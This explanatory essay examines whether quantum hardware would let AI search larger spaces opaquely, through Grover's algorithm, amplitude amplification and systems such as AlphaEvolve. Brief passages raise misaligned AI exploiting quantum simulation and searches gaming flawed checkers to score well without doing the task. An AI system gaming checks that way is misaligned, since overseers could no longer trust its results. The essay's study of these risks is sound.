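# Quantum computers as hardware for AI search: how far they would enlarge what AI can explore, how opaque the search would be, and when

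## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

A quantum computer stores information in the states of very small physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and solves some problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. (Ordinary computers, and the methods that run on them, are called "classical".) Physicists saw the potential in the 1980s. Interest grew rapidly in the 1990s, when researchers found quantum algorithms that could in principle break widely used encryption, but for decades the hardware lagged far behind the theory. The hardware has begun to catch up. Still, in *Mind the gaps*, a survey of the remaining obstacles, Eisert and Preskill (2025) find few practical uses so far and write that no one knows when broadly beneficial applications will run.

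Search is one of the main ways artificial intelligence gets results. A trained model proposes candidates, such as game moves, programs, proofs or molecules, and a checking procedure tests them and keeps the good ones. Testing takes time and money, which limits how many candidates a system can try. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, one of the best-known quantum algorithms, is also a search algorithm. One might therefore claim that quantum computers would let AI systems search far larger spaces than they can now, and in ways that people could not follow.

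### The claim as an argument

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) mostly thought that people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, do not need a deep understanding of quantum computing. But one of their open questions is whether quantum speedups could lead to opaque AI by making "raw search" practical where designers would otherwise have worked "from first principles".

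Suppose an engineer wants a program that schedules trains. She can derive one from an understanding of railways, in which case she has a reason for each part of it. Or she can have a computer test an enormous number of candidate programs and keep the one with the best score, in which case she knows only how well it scored. Raw search takes less thought but more computing power, so it becomes more attractive as computing power gets cheaper. Sevilla makes the same point conditionally in *Quantum Computing*, a later report on which research in the area deserves funding: if growth in computing power makes AI more opaque, then advances in quantum computing might raise the risk of opaque and misaligned systems. This argument would apply to any new source of computing power, so how much it should worry anyone depends on how much quantum machines would add to the classical chips that AI developers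 are buying anyway.

Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, warned of a related but separate risk, that a misaligned AI could use quantum computers to simulate molecules and so do chemistry without a laboratory. Physicists expect very large quantum gains in simulating molecules, but these would not be evidence of large gains in search.

The claim about search needs four premises:

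1. Quantum hardware enlarges what a search can cover.
2. The gain survives in the searches AI systems actually run, which a trained model steers, and on real machines, which make errors.
3. Such searches are harder for people to follow or check than the searches they would replace.
4. The hardware arrives early enough to matter for AI.

Each of these can fail on its own. A theorem may show that a quantum search takes fewer steps without showing that it takes less time, since quantum steps are slow and error correction makes them slower. The searches might be thoroughly opaque but bring too little gain to be worth running. Hardware that comes in twenty years will have to compete with the classical AI of that time. Eisert and Preskill list faster optimization and better machine learning among the field's hopes, but see a large gap between those hopes and what anyone has rigorously established.

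### How an AI search works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a good example of AI search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and they explain how it works with a puzzle about graphs. The goal is to draw as many lines as possible between pairs of 50 points, with no three points forming a triangle and no four forming a closed loop.

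Fifty points make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each pair either has a line between its points or does not. That gives 2^1225 possible graphs, a number with 369 digits. The set of all candidates that a search could return is its search space. If a candidate is defined by n yes-or-no choices, the space contains 2^n candidates, so each further choice doubles it.

The checker is the procedure that determines whether, or how well, a candidate meets the goal. Here it counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for every triangle and every loop of four. Checking one graph is quick, but there are more than 10^368 graphs, far too many to check them all. A computer that had checked a billion graphs a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27.

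The standard way around this is local search. It starts with a random graph, adds or removes one line at a time, keeps each change that raises the score, and stops when no single change helps. It tends to get stuck at that point even though much better graphs exist.

AlphaEvolve searches through computer programs that produce graphs, instead of through the graphs themselves. It starts with a few simple programs. In each round, a large language model receives some of the better programs and writes variations on them. The checker then runs each new program and scores its graph, and the high scorers go into the next round. The language model is the learned guide, meaning a trained model that proposes or ranks candidates. Calling it takes vastly more computation than adding a line to a graph, so the search may test thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than local search does. It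 can still do better because elegant objects tend to have short programs, while most of the messy dead ends do not. The best graph for this puzzle, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines but can be produced by a short program.

For most of their work, Georgiev and colleagues had the model write programs that themselves search. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates. The outer search is over a small number of programs, each of which takes a lot of computation to evaluate, and the inner search is over many graphs that each take little. Anyone who proposes adding a quantum computer has to specify which search it would speed up. The inner search seems the more natural choice because its checker is small and simple, whereas each check in the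 outer search requires running an arbitrary program for the full 100 seconds.

The method matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. It did worse where the score did not change smoothly enough to guide the search. Georgiev and colleagues concede that the evolved search programs are not easy to interpret, though the objects they find can still be studied. At least in mathematics, then, AI search on classical hardware is already hard to follow, even if its results are easy to inspect, so a quantum search would not be replacing a transparent one.

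Newer systems give the guide a larger role. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, divide the usual design into a proposer, an evaluator and a search algorithm that picks which past candidates the proposer sees. In AlphaEvolve, people set the rule for picking candidates before the run. In AgentDiscover, the picking is left to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code with tools, which looks up earlier attempts in a database and changes strategy as it goes. Its programs would have beaten every human competitor in seven past AtCoder programming contests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found that several checkers from earlier work had flaws that let a candidate score well without doing the task. Any strong search, quantum or classical, can exploit such flaws because it finds whatever the checker rewards.

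Coverage is the size of the search space a method can deal with, given a fixed number of checks. A blind method with a trillion checks can try every combination of about 40 yes-or-no choices, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. AlphaEvolve makes progress with 1,225 choices, mainly because the guide and the regularity of the problem make nearly all of the space irrelevant. Checking speed is a small part of the reason.

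### Superposition, measurement and interference

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex numbers, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Afterwards the qubit is in the state that was measured, and the original amplitudes are lost.

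Because amplitudes can be negative, they can cancel each other. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, compares two states of a qubit: "plus", with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and "minus", with 1/√2 and −1/√2. Measuring either state gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so measurement alone cannot tell them apart. A standard operation called the Hadamard step turns amplitudes (α, β) into ((α + β)/√2, (α − β)/√2). After this step, plus becomes (1, 0), which always gives 0 when measured, and minus becomes (0, 1), which always gives 1. In the plus case, the amplitude for outcome 1 received two contributions, +½ and −½, which cancelled. This cancellation is called interference, and ordinary probabilities cannot produce it because they are never negative.

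A register of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A probability distribution over n random bits takes just as many numbers to write down, as de Wolf (2019) points out in the lecture notes *Quantum Computing*, so the count alone doesn't explain a quantum computer's power, though people sometimes assume it does. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel each other.

Consider the smallest search worth the name, with two yes-or-no choices and hence four candidates: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Start two qubits at 0 and apply the Hadamard step to each. Every candidate now has amplitude ½. Suppose the checker returns "yes" for 10 alone. An engineer can rebuild any classical checker out of Toffoli gates (a Toffoli gate is a basic logic step on three qubits, which flips the third if the other two are both 1), and the rebuilt checker works on superpositions too. Run it once, with an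 extra qubit to hold the verdict, and the state is

½|00⟩|no⟩ + ½|01⟩|no⟩ + ½|10⟩|yes⟩ + ½|11⟩|no⟩.

After one run of the checker, the state contains all four verdicts, which is why people often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at the same time. Measuring the state gives only one of the four terms, each with probability (½)² = ¼, and destroys the other three. It would work just as well to use two coin tosses to pick a candidate and then check it. With three qubits there are eight amplitudes of about 0.354, and the chance of seeing any one candidate is 1 in 8. For the graph puzzle it would be 1 in 2^1225. Copying the state first and measuring the copies is not possible, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied.

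Any gain therefore has to come from interference after the checking and before the measurement. One of the earliest examples is an algorithm by David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa, which fits on two qubits. It determines whether the checker returns the same result for all four candidates or "yes" for exactly two of them, given a guarantee that one of these is true. With a small change to the circuit, the checker records "yes" by flipping the sign of a candidate's amplitude. If it returns "yes" for 01 and 10, the amplitudes change as follows.

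| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | A measurement at this point gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard step on both qubits | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | any of the four, with probability ¼ each |
| Checker runs once | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | any of the four, with probability ¼ each |
| Hadamard step on both qubits again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11, for certain |

In the last row the amplitude of 00 is half the sum of the four amplitudes above it, ½(½ − ½ − ½ + ½) = 0, so the result cannot be 00. If all the verdicts had been the same, the amplitudes would not have cancelled and the result would certainly have been 00. A reading of 00 therefore means "all the same", and any other reading means "split". The quantum method needs one run of the checker to tell which, while a classical method that must never be wrong can need three.

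The gain is real but rather peculiar, because the answer describes the four verdicts together and we still don't know any single one. "Yes" to 00 and 11 would have led to the same reading. The gain also shrinks if the classical program is allowed occasional mistakes. As de Wolf notes, it can then check two candidates at random and guess from whether their verdicts agree, and a few more samples make the chance of error as small as desired, however many candidates there are. The apparent advantage of a quantum algorithm depends a good deal on which classical method it is compared with.

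The same three steps are useless for the original task. If "yes" applies only to 10, the final amplitudes are ½, −½, ½ and ½, so a measurement returns each candidate with probability ¼, which is no better than a random guess. The pattern of cancellation has to suit the problem. Grover's algorithm uses a pattern suited to finding an accepted candidate, and it needs about the square root of the number of checks that blind classical search needs.

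### Speedups, and the machine they assume

Schiffer defines quantum speedup as the ratio of the time a classical computer needs to the time a quantum computer needs, as a function of the size of the problem. Because the ratio depends on size, the same quantum algorithm can be slower than a classical computer on small problems and faster on large ones. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum method needs about the square root of the classical number of steps, so a million where the classical method takes a trillion. With an exponential speedup, the classical time grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger, while the quantum time stays manageable. Sevilla and Moreno treat quadratic speedup as the usual case.

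Many of the theorems cover only the number of calls to the checker, not what happens inside it, which is why the technical literature calls a checker an "oracle". De Wolf warns that an exponential gap in the number of calls does not by itself mean an exponential gap in computation. This matters for AI search because the checker may be the part that takes the most computation.

The amplitudes in the table also assume error-free hardware. If a stray disturbance flips the sign of the |1⟩ part of one qubit just before the last step, the result will wrongly indicate that a checker is split when it returned the same verdict everywhere. Eisert and Preskill write that two-qubit operations in today's processors fail roughly once in every 200 to 1,000 attempts, and that a broadly useful machine might have to carry out a trillion of them. Engineers can use error correction to combine many unreliable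 physical qubits into one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit. In Eisert and Preskill's example, this takes about 1,000 physical qubits. A computer is fault-tolerant if it can run long computations correctly even though its physical parts make errors. In theory, this is possible as long as the error rate stays below a certain threshold and the errors are not too strongly linked.

### Three ways AI and quantum computing meet

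"Quantum AI" can mean an AI that runs on quantum hardware, a classical AI that calls a quantum computer for part of a job, or the use of AI to build better quantum computers. Headlines conflate these, and the evidence on them is very uneven. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues, 2025, revised December 2026), a perspective by more than thirty researchers from both fields, reviews all three.

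An AI that runs on quantum hardware has a quantum circuit in place of some or all of its neural network, and needs the quantum machine for training and for every later use. Researchers have built small models like this. According to Acampora and colleagues, these models have shown no practical advantage on standard classical data sets, and no claimed advantage has survived systematic comparison with well-tuned classical models. The prospects may be better for data that come from quantum experiments. Proposals for quantum "reasoning" would evaluate many rules in superposition, but they have the same limitation as the two-qubit search. Acampora and colleagues point out that a measurement returns only one inference per run, so a speedup would have to come from interference, and that nobody has demonstrated such a speedup.

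A classical AI that calls a quantum subroutine keeps its trained model on ordinary chips, sends the quantum computer a well-defined job and gets back an ordinary answer. Sevilla and Moreno left open whether advanced systems would work this way or be fully quantum agents. In a later report, Sevilla leans towards quantum computing as a service that programmers call without thinking about what is inside. The claim about search is most plausible for this kind of system. In the graph puzzle, the language model would still write the search program, and a quantum computer would run the inner search and return a single graph, whose lines and triangles a laptop can count instantly. Neither the language model nor the graph would be more opaque than it is today, so any new opacity would have to come from the quantum search.

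AI already helps to build quantum computers, with solid results. Acampora and colleagues describe machine learning as well established for tuning devices, controlling qubits and using error signals to work out what went wrong, with several demonstrations on hardware at scale. This work doesn't enlarge the space that an AI can search, but it could mean that a quantum computer able to do so arrives sooner.

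## What "a larger search space" means on a quantum computer

The graph puzzle has 2^1225 candidates whether a laptop or a quantum computer searches them. Hardware can change only how much of that space a search covers. For blind search, we can measure coverage in yes-or-no choices, each of which doubles the number of candidates. A classical computer that makes a thousand times as many checks therefore covers only about ten more choices. To judge the claim about larger search spaces, we need to know how many more choices a quantum computer would cover with the same number of checks.

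### Why 2^n amplitudes are not 2^n tries

Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, but a single run of the checker does not amount to a trillion tries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in his 2005 essay *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that many popular articles give the impression that it does.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, calculated the best chance of success from a single run. In their set-up, the checker accepts either no candidates or one at an unknown position, and the computer has to detect that candidate without ever raising a false alarm. A classical computer that checks one candidate at random succeeds with probability 1/2^n. Checking all the candidates in superposition and then measuring does no better, as in the two-qubit example. The best possible use of a single run raises the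 probability to about 4/2^n, which is one in 275 billion for forty choices.

The chance is so small because the checker changes only one of a trillion amplitudes, and that amplitude is only about a millionth. The resulting state is almost identical to the state the computer would be in if the checker had accepted nothing, and no measurement can reliably tell two nearly identical states apart. Starting with more amplitude on the accepted candidate would help, but nobody knows which candidate that is. Repeating the check helps more on a quantum computer than on a classical one.

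### Grover's algorithm on four candidates

Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes and alternates two operations. First, the checker flips the sign of the accepted candidate's amplitude. Then a "reflection about the mean" moves each amplitude a to the opposite side of the average amplitude m, so that a becomes 2m − a.

The candidates are again 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the checker returns "yes" only for 10. All four amplitudes start at ½. The checker flips the sign for 10, which leaves ½, ½, −½ and ½, with a mean of ¼. The reflection turns each ½ into 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, and it turns −½ into 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1. A measurement now gives 10 with certainty after one run of the checker, while a classical search can need three.

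The computer cannot read its own amplitudes, so it cannot calculate the mean and subtract. Zalka describes the reflection in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* as three steps that don't require knowing the amplitudes: a Hadamard step on every qubit, a sign flip for every string except the one that is all zeros, and another Hadamard step on every qubit.

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | A measurement at this point gives |
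|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard step on both qubits | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | any of the four, with probability ¼ each |
| Checker flips the sign of 10 | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | any of the four, with probability ¼ each |
| Hadamard step on both qubits | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ | any of the four, with probability ¼ each |
| Sign flip for all except 00 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | any of the four, with probability ¼ each |
| Hadamard step on both qubits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10, for certain |

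Deutsch and Jozsa's algorithm would stop after the third row, where a measurement is no better than a guess for this task. Two more steps make the contributions to the three wrong candidates cancel and the contributions to the correct one, 10, add up.

### More candidates, more rounds

Four candidates are a special case. With eight, each amplitude starts at about 0.354, so the computer has a 12.5% chance of returning the accepted candidate. One round raises that candidate's amplitude to 0.884 and its chance to 78%, and a second round raises the chance to 94.5%. A third round moves the amplitudes past the best point and lowers the chance to 33%, so the result depends on when the computer stops.

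Zalka treats each round as a turn through a fixed angle φ, where cos φ = 1 − 2/N and N is the number of candidates. We can picture this as the turning of an arrow of length 1 whose height is the amplitude of the accepted candidate. The arrow starts at φ/2 above the horizontal, so the chance of success after T rounds is sin²(Tφ + φ/2). For N = 4, φ is 60 degrees, and one round takes the arrow from 30 degrees to the vertical. For large N, φ is close to 2/√N radians, and the arrow reaches the vertical after about (π/4)√N rounds.

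The square root arises because probabilities are squares of amplitudes. Early on, each round adds about 2/√N to the accepted candidate's amplitude. After k rounds the amplitude is about 2k/√N and the chance of success is about 4k²/N, whereas k classical checks give a chance of k/N. Until the arrow gets near the vertical, doing ten times as many rounds makes success a hundred times as likely, compared with ten times for classical checks.

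With forty yes-or-no choices, N is 2^40 and √N is 1,048,576, so the algorithm takes about 820,000 rounds. A classical computer needs up to 1.1 trillion checks, or half that on average. With only 1,000 checks, the chance of success is about one in a billion on a classical computer and about one in 275,000 on a quantum computer. Zalka also found that stopping early, and starting over after a failure, reduces the average number of rounds by about 12%.

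A round takes more work than a classical check. The checker produces intermediate results, and as Bennett and colleagues explain, parts of a superposition with different intermediate results cannot interfere. The computer therefore has to run the checker forwards, record the answer and run the checker backwards to clear the intermediate results, which roughly doubles the work. Slow quantum steps and error correction add far more to the running time, but they don't change the number of rounds.

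The algorithm also needs a yes-or-no test for each candidate. For the graph puzzle, the test could be whether a graph has at least 170 lines and no triangle or loop of four lines. If S candidates pass, the number of rounds falls to about (π/4)√(N/S).

### What the square root does for coverage

Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) rounds to search all combinations of n yes-or-no choices, so the number of checks that exhausts k choices classically exhausts about 2k on a quantum computer. A trillion checks cover about 40 choices classically and about 80 with Grover's algorithm. Eighty choices give about a trillion times as many candidates as 40, but a designer could use the gain to add only about 40 more components to a design, each either present or absent.

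The same holds for a blind search through sequences of moves. With ten options at every step, a classical computer can search every sequence of six moves in a million checks, while a quantum computer can search every sequence of twelve moves in about a million rounds, because there are 10^12 of them and the square root of 10^12 is a million. The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth, and taking the square root halves the exponent, so the quantum search reaches about twice as deep.

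Doubling the depth is far from enough for the graph puzzle. Grover's algorithm would need about 10^184 rounds to find a single best graph among 2^1225, which is as infeasible as the 10^368 checks a classical search would need. A quantum computer could help there only by speeding up a search that is already well guided, like AlphaEvolve's. Amplitude amplification, the general form of Grover's algorithm, can start from a guide's guesses instead of from equal amplitudes.

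### Why no quantum method does better on a blind search

Bennett and colleagues proved that no pattern of interference can give blind search more than a square-root speedup. According to Aaronson's essay, they had the result in 1994, two years before Grover's algorithm.

Their proof compares two runs of the same quantum algorithm. In one run the checker accepts nothing, and in the other it accepts a single candidate, y. The algorithm can find y only if the two runs end in clearly different states. Because the two checkers differ only on y, each check can increase the distance between the states by at most twice the amplitude that the first run has on y at that moment.

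At each check, the squared amplitudes of all N candidates add up to at most 1. Over T checks the total is at most T, so at least one candidate, y, has squared amplitudes that add up to no more than T/N. The sizes of y's T amplitudes then add up to at most T/√N, a maximum reached when they are all equal. After T checks the two states are therefore at most 2T/√N apart. Telling them apart reliably requires a distance of around 1, so T has to be of the order of √N. With forty choices and 10,000 checks, the distance is at most 0.02, whatever the algorithm does between checks.

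Zalka sharpened the argument to show that, for any number of checks up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm has a higher chance of finding the candidate than Grover's.

The theorem covers algorithms that use the checker without examining how it works. Bennett and colleagues stress that it does not rule out fast quantum algorithms for the NP-complete problems, a family of hard problems whose solutions are easy to check and for which a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. Such an algorithm would have to exploit the structure of the particular problem. In *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), John Watrous sees little hope that the NP-complete problems have enough structure for this.

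One could also ask a different question about the checker's verdicts, as Deutsch and Jozsa's algorithm does, relying on a guarantee about them. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that an AI has proved a limit he and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009. If the verdicts are random, with no such guarantee, a quantum computer cannot answer any yes-or-no question about them superpolynomially faster than a classical one. Square-root and other fixed-power speedups are still possible, but exponential ones are not. Most experts expected this result, so it mostly confirms the usual view of unstructured search.

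### Many machines at once

AI developers usually get more computing power by running more chips in parallel. Splitting the candidates among P machines makes a classical blind search P times faster.

P quantum machines can also divide up the N candidates. Each machine then searches N/P of them in about (π/4)√(N/P) rounds, so the search finishes only √P times sooner. With forty choices, one machine needs about 820,000 rounds, while a hundred machines need about 82,000 rounds each, or 8.2 million in total. Zalka proved that nothing substantially better is possible, even if the machines share a joint quantum state.

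*Grover's Algorithm vs AES*, a post by the security consultant Ivezic, gives an extreme example. A key for AES-128, a widely used encryption standard, consists of 128 yes-or-no choices. Finding the key with Grover's algorithm would take about 2^64 checks, which would take one machine more than 500,000 years even at a microsecond each. Ivezic cites a calculation by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that finishing within a decade would require about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel.

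In a run of T rounds, one quantum machine covers about 1.6 × T² candidates, and P machines cover P times as many. P classical machines making T checks each cover P × T candidates in total. For any equal number of machines, the quantum advantage is therefore a factor of about 1.6 × T. If every run has to stop after 1,000 rounds, the factor is about 1,600. Quantum hardware helps blind search most when each run can last a very long time without interruption, which is awkward for systems like AlphaEvolve that give each program only a short time to run.

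### Does Grover's algorithm offer an advantage at all?

Nobody seriously disputes the theorems, but their implications are less clear for a real problem, where people can read the checker's code. Stoudenmire and Waintal argue in *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (2023) that the usual comparison is unfair to classical computers. The first version of their paper was titled "Grover's Algorithm Offers No Quantum Advantage".

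To run Grover's algorithm, someone has to program the checker as a quantum circuit. Stoudenmire and Waintal would give the classical computer that circuit too. One of their examples is the equation b² − 26b + 169 = 0. Anyone who reads the equation can work out that b is 13, without testing values one after another or in superposition.

They then describe a classical algorithm that uses the circuit to simulate the checker acting once on an equal superposition of all the candidates. Measuring this state on a real quantum computer would give one random candidate, but a simulation can calculate the sum of the amplitudes that go with the verdict "yes", which gives the number of accepted candidates. The algorithm then fixes the last bit at 0 and counts again. If the count is zero, the last bit must be 1. After n such steps it has a complete solution.

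Suppose the checker accepts only the two-bit string 10. The first count is one. With the last bit fixed at 0, the count is still one, so the last bit is 0. With the first bit fixed at 0 as well, the count drops to zero, so the first bit is 1 and the answer is 10.

The difficulty is the amount of computation the simulation needs. A simple method would keep track of all 2^n amplitudes, which takes no less computation than checking every candidate. Stoudenmire and Waintal use tensor networks, a compressed way of storing quantum states that works well when the qubits have little entanglement, meaning that they can almost be described separately. The qubits have very little entanglement between rounds of Grover's algorithm, but they can become highly entangled while the checker is running.

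They tested the method on satisfiability problems, in which a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. When each condition linked only variables close together in a line, the method took under a second for 40 variables and about two seconds for 60. Grover's algorithm would need hundreds of millions of rounds to find a single solution among the 2^60 candidates for 60 variables.

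Aaronson responded scathingly in *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!*. It is easy to prove that a classical search that only calls the checker needs on the order of 2^n calls, so an algorithm that needs only n must get information some other way, in this case from the circuit. He wrote that researchers call Grover's speedup "generic" because it applies to any checker treated as a black box, not because it beats the best classical method for every checker, which would be trivially false. A much older paper, *Classical simulation of quantum algorithms using the tensor product representation*, had shown that a classical computer can efficiently simulate Grover's algorithm for some simple checkers.

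In the comments on Aaronson's post, Alex Meiburg explained why the new method was unlikely to help with hard problems. It is fast when the conditions form something like a chain or a tree, but classical programs can already solve those cases. Otherwise, the entanglement grows quickly, and so does the computation required. The preprint's timings seem to support this. A commenter on Aaronson's follow-up, *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, noted that they rose from 21 seconds for 30 variables to 6.5 hours for 40. That is about a 1,100-fold increase, close to the 1,024-fold increase expected from exhaustive search.

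The follow-up also gives Aaronson's main counterexample, Circuit-SAT, the task of finding an input that makes a given logic circuit output 1. The classical and quantum computers both have the full circuit. Nobody had found a classical algorithm even slightly better than trying every input, while Grover's algorithm needs only about the square root of that number of tries. This quantum advantage is very plausible but unproven, because someone might still discover a better classical algorithm.

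In his longer reply, which Aaronson posted in the comments, Waintal agreed that Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup when the checker is a black box, and that it may still give one for Circuit-SAT when the circuit is known. He defended the paper's title on practical grounds. A classical computer is faster on small problems, and he estimated that a quantum computer would take tens of millions of years to solve the problems large enough for it to be faster.

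In the more careful November 2024 version of the paper, Stoudenmire and Waintal accept that their method would probably do no better than exhaustive search on the hardest Circuit-SAT problems or on inverting a cryptographic function such as SHA-256. They still consider a practical speedup unrealistic, estimating that a problem with 80 choices would take hundreds of years on an error-corrected machine. That estimate depends on assumptions about hardware, and the theorems neither support nor refute it.

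One argument from the exchange no longer works. Ronald de Wolf had pointed out that if Grover's algorithm gave no speedup on general satisfiability, the strong exponential-time hypothesis would be false. This is the hypothesis that no classical algorithm can stay much faster than exhaustive search as the conditions get longer. It is false, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An AI found a classical algorithm that eventually beats even Grover's square-root speedup when the conditions have a fixed maximum length. This doesn't support the claim of "no advantage", because the algorithm does not cover hard search problems in general, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

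Aaronson was right about the theory, but Stoudenmire and Waintal's point about access to the code matters a good deal for AI search. The developers of a system like AlphaEvolve write the checker or can at least read it, and they can use what they know about the problem to choose a better classical method than blind search. Grover's square-root speedup is measured against blind search, which is rarely the best method they have.

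## Searches steered by a learned model

Grover's algorithm does not use what a trained model has learned about where good candidates are likely to be. Amplitude amplification does, by starting from the model's proposals, as Brassard, Høyer and colleagues showed in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* (2000). Starting from those proposals is much closer to what AI systems do, and it leaves less for the quantum computer to add.

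### Amplitude amplification

Suppose each run of a guide has probability p of producing any candidate that passes the check. A classical computer runs the guide and checks the result, repeating until a candidate passes, which takes 1/p runs on average.

A quantum computer runs the guide once without measuring the result. This gives a superposition of everything the guide might have proposed, in which the size of each candidate's amplitude is the square root of its probability. Measuring now would amount to one ordinary try. Instead, the computer repeats this round:

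1. The checker flips the sign of every acceptable candidate's amplitude.
2. The guide runs backwards.
3. The computer flips the sign of every string except the one that is all zeros.
4. The guide runs forwards again.

Grover's algorithm is the special case in which the "guide" is a Hadamard step on every qubit, which gives every candidate the same probability. The turning arrow also describes the general case. It starts at an angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = √p, and each round turns it by 2θ. After m rounds the chance of success is sin²((2m + 1)θ), and the arrow is close to vertical after about 0.79/√p rounds.

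If a guide succeeds once in a hundred runs, the arrow starts at 5.7 degrees. Seven rounds bring it to 86 degrees, where a measurement gives an acceptable candidate with probability 99.5%. This takes 15 runs of the guide, one at the start and two in each round. A classical search takes 100 runs on average and would succeed within 15 runs only 14% of the time. If the guide succeeds once in a trillion runs, the quantum search takes about 1.6 million runs, while a classical search takes a trillion on average.

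| Chance of success per run of the guide | Classical runs, on average | Quantum rounds | Runs of the guide in the quantum search | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 785,398 | 1,570,797 | 637,000 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 785 | 1,571 | 637 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 78 | 157 | 64 times |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 7 | 15 | 6.7 times |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 times |

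### The better the guide, the smaller the gain

If training improves a guide from one success in a million runs to one in a hundred, the classical search needs 10,000 times less computation, but the quantum search needs only about 100 times less. The quantum advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of 637 to less than 7. Quantum hardware that is seven times slower than classical hardware would cancel the remaining advantage.

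A classical search could also match a quantum one by using a better guide. If a guide succeeds once in a million runs, raising its success rate to about one in 1,600 would let a classical search do as well as a quantum search with the original guide. AI developers can therefore choose between building a quantum computer for the guide they have and training a better guide.

Quantum search makes it possible to find candidates that the guide is very unlikely to propose. With a million runs, a classical search can be expected to find a candidate that the guide proposes once in a million times, while a quantum search can find one that it proposes once in 400 billion times. Suppose a program differs from the guide's usual output by a series of unusual choices, each of which the guide makes one time in ten. A million classical runs can find programs with about six such choices, and a million quantum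 runs can find programs with nearly twelve. Grover's algorithm gives the same doubling for blind search, but here it applies only to the choices that the guide gets wrong.

The rule has an exception when the guide is usually right but occasionally very wrong. Montanaro's *Quantum search with advice* (2009) considers a guide that ranks candidates from most to least likely. A classical search goes down the list, so a solution in position x takes x checks. Montanaro's quantum algorithm splits the list into blocks of increasing size and runs Grover's algorithm on each, which takes a number of checks proportional to √x. The average saving can then be far more than a square root. Suppose the chance that the solution is in position x is proportional to 1/x^1.75, and the list has a trillion entries. By Montanaro's formulas, the classical search needs about 2,000 checks on average, while the quantum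 search needs at most about 20.

The guide's first suggestion is correct about half the time in this example, so in a typical case there is nothing to speed up. The classical average is high because in rare cases the solution is millions of places down the list. A quantum computer would therefore help a developer a lot if those cases had to be solved, but little if the developer could give up on them.

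### Knowing when to stop

Too many rounds of amplitude amplification rotate the quantum state past the correct answers, which lowers the chance of measuring one. This is more likely when the learned model guiding the search is good. Suppose designers plan seven rounds because they expect the model to succeed 1% of the time. If it actually succeeds 4% of the time, those seven rounds lower its chance of success to 1.5%. With a model that is right three times out of four, a single round lowers the chance to zero. Designers seldom know the model's success rate, p, for a new problem. Brassard and colleagues therefore choose the number of rounds at random from a range that grows after each failure, which needs only on the order of 1/√p runs of the model.

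Another solution is to train the guide for the number of rounds that will follow. Cai, Deng and Chen (2026) tried this in *Do Quantum AIs Dream in Paths?*, using a classical computer to simulate the quantum one. Their guide proposed sequences of up to eight moves, with three options for each move, to solve a sliding puzzle with five tiles and 120 positions. For a single round, the ideal guide proposes a solution exactly 25% of the time, because the round then raises the chance of success to 100%. Three ordinary samples from the same guide would succeed 58% of the time. Training towards this 25% target also left the guide proposing several solutions, whereas ordinary training tended to settle on one.

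On puzzles not used in training, four quantum rounds with a trained neural guide succeeded 50% of the time. The best of 27 classical alternatives with the same number of guide runs succeeded 13% of the time. But an untrained guide that picked every move at random succeeded 54% of the time when four quantum rounds followed it. Cai and colleagues also note that breadth-first search, an elementary classical method that works outwards from the starting position, solves all of these puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that guides for quantum searches need a different kind of training. It does not support the claim that a quantum search would beat the best classical method, and the comparison leaves out all hardware costs.

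### What the guide and the checker must be able to do

The guide and the checker both have to accept superpositions. They also have to run as reversible circuits, because each round runs the guide backwards and clears the checker's intermediate results. The checker has to give the same verdict on the same candidate every time.

A language model can meet these conditions in principle, because its weights are fixed and the variety in its output comes from random numbers. Brassard and colleagues show how to handle any classical guide of this sort by searching over the random numbers. The circuit turns each set of numbers into a proposal and checks it, and the search looks for a set that leads to a good proposal. If the classical method takes an expected time T, the quantum version takes on the order of √T, not counting the considerable extra computation needed to run a neural network as a quantum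 circuit.

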